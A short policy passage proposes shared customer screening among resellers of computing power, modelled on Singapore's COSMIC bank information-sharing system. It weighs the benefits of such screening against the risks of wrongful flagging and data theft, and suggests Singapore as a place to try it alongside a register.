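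Shared screening would let resellers exchange information about their customers. Singapore's banks have had such a system, called COSMIC, since April 2024. Six large banks can share information about a customer whose behaviour raises enough red flags, and a specific law protects them when they do. Resellers of computing power could use a similar service to detect a corporate group that splits its orders among several of them. Small resellers would also no longer each have to pay to trace the same parent company.

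A mistake by a shared service would do much more harm than a mistake by one reseller, because a wrongly flagged start-up may be refused by every reseller. COSMIC's rules require a bank to give the customer a chance to explain before closing its account, and a service for resellers would need the same protection. It would also need permission from competition authorities, and its files would attract thieves.

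Shared screening and a register would work better together, because the register would determine who may see the shared files and who is accountable for misusing them. Singapore would be a sensible place to try both, since many of the overseas affiliates are there and its regulators already know how to run such a system. But Singapore may not want to do so if the main purpose is to enforce an American rule.
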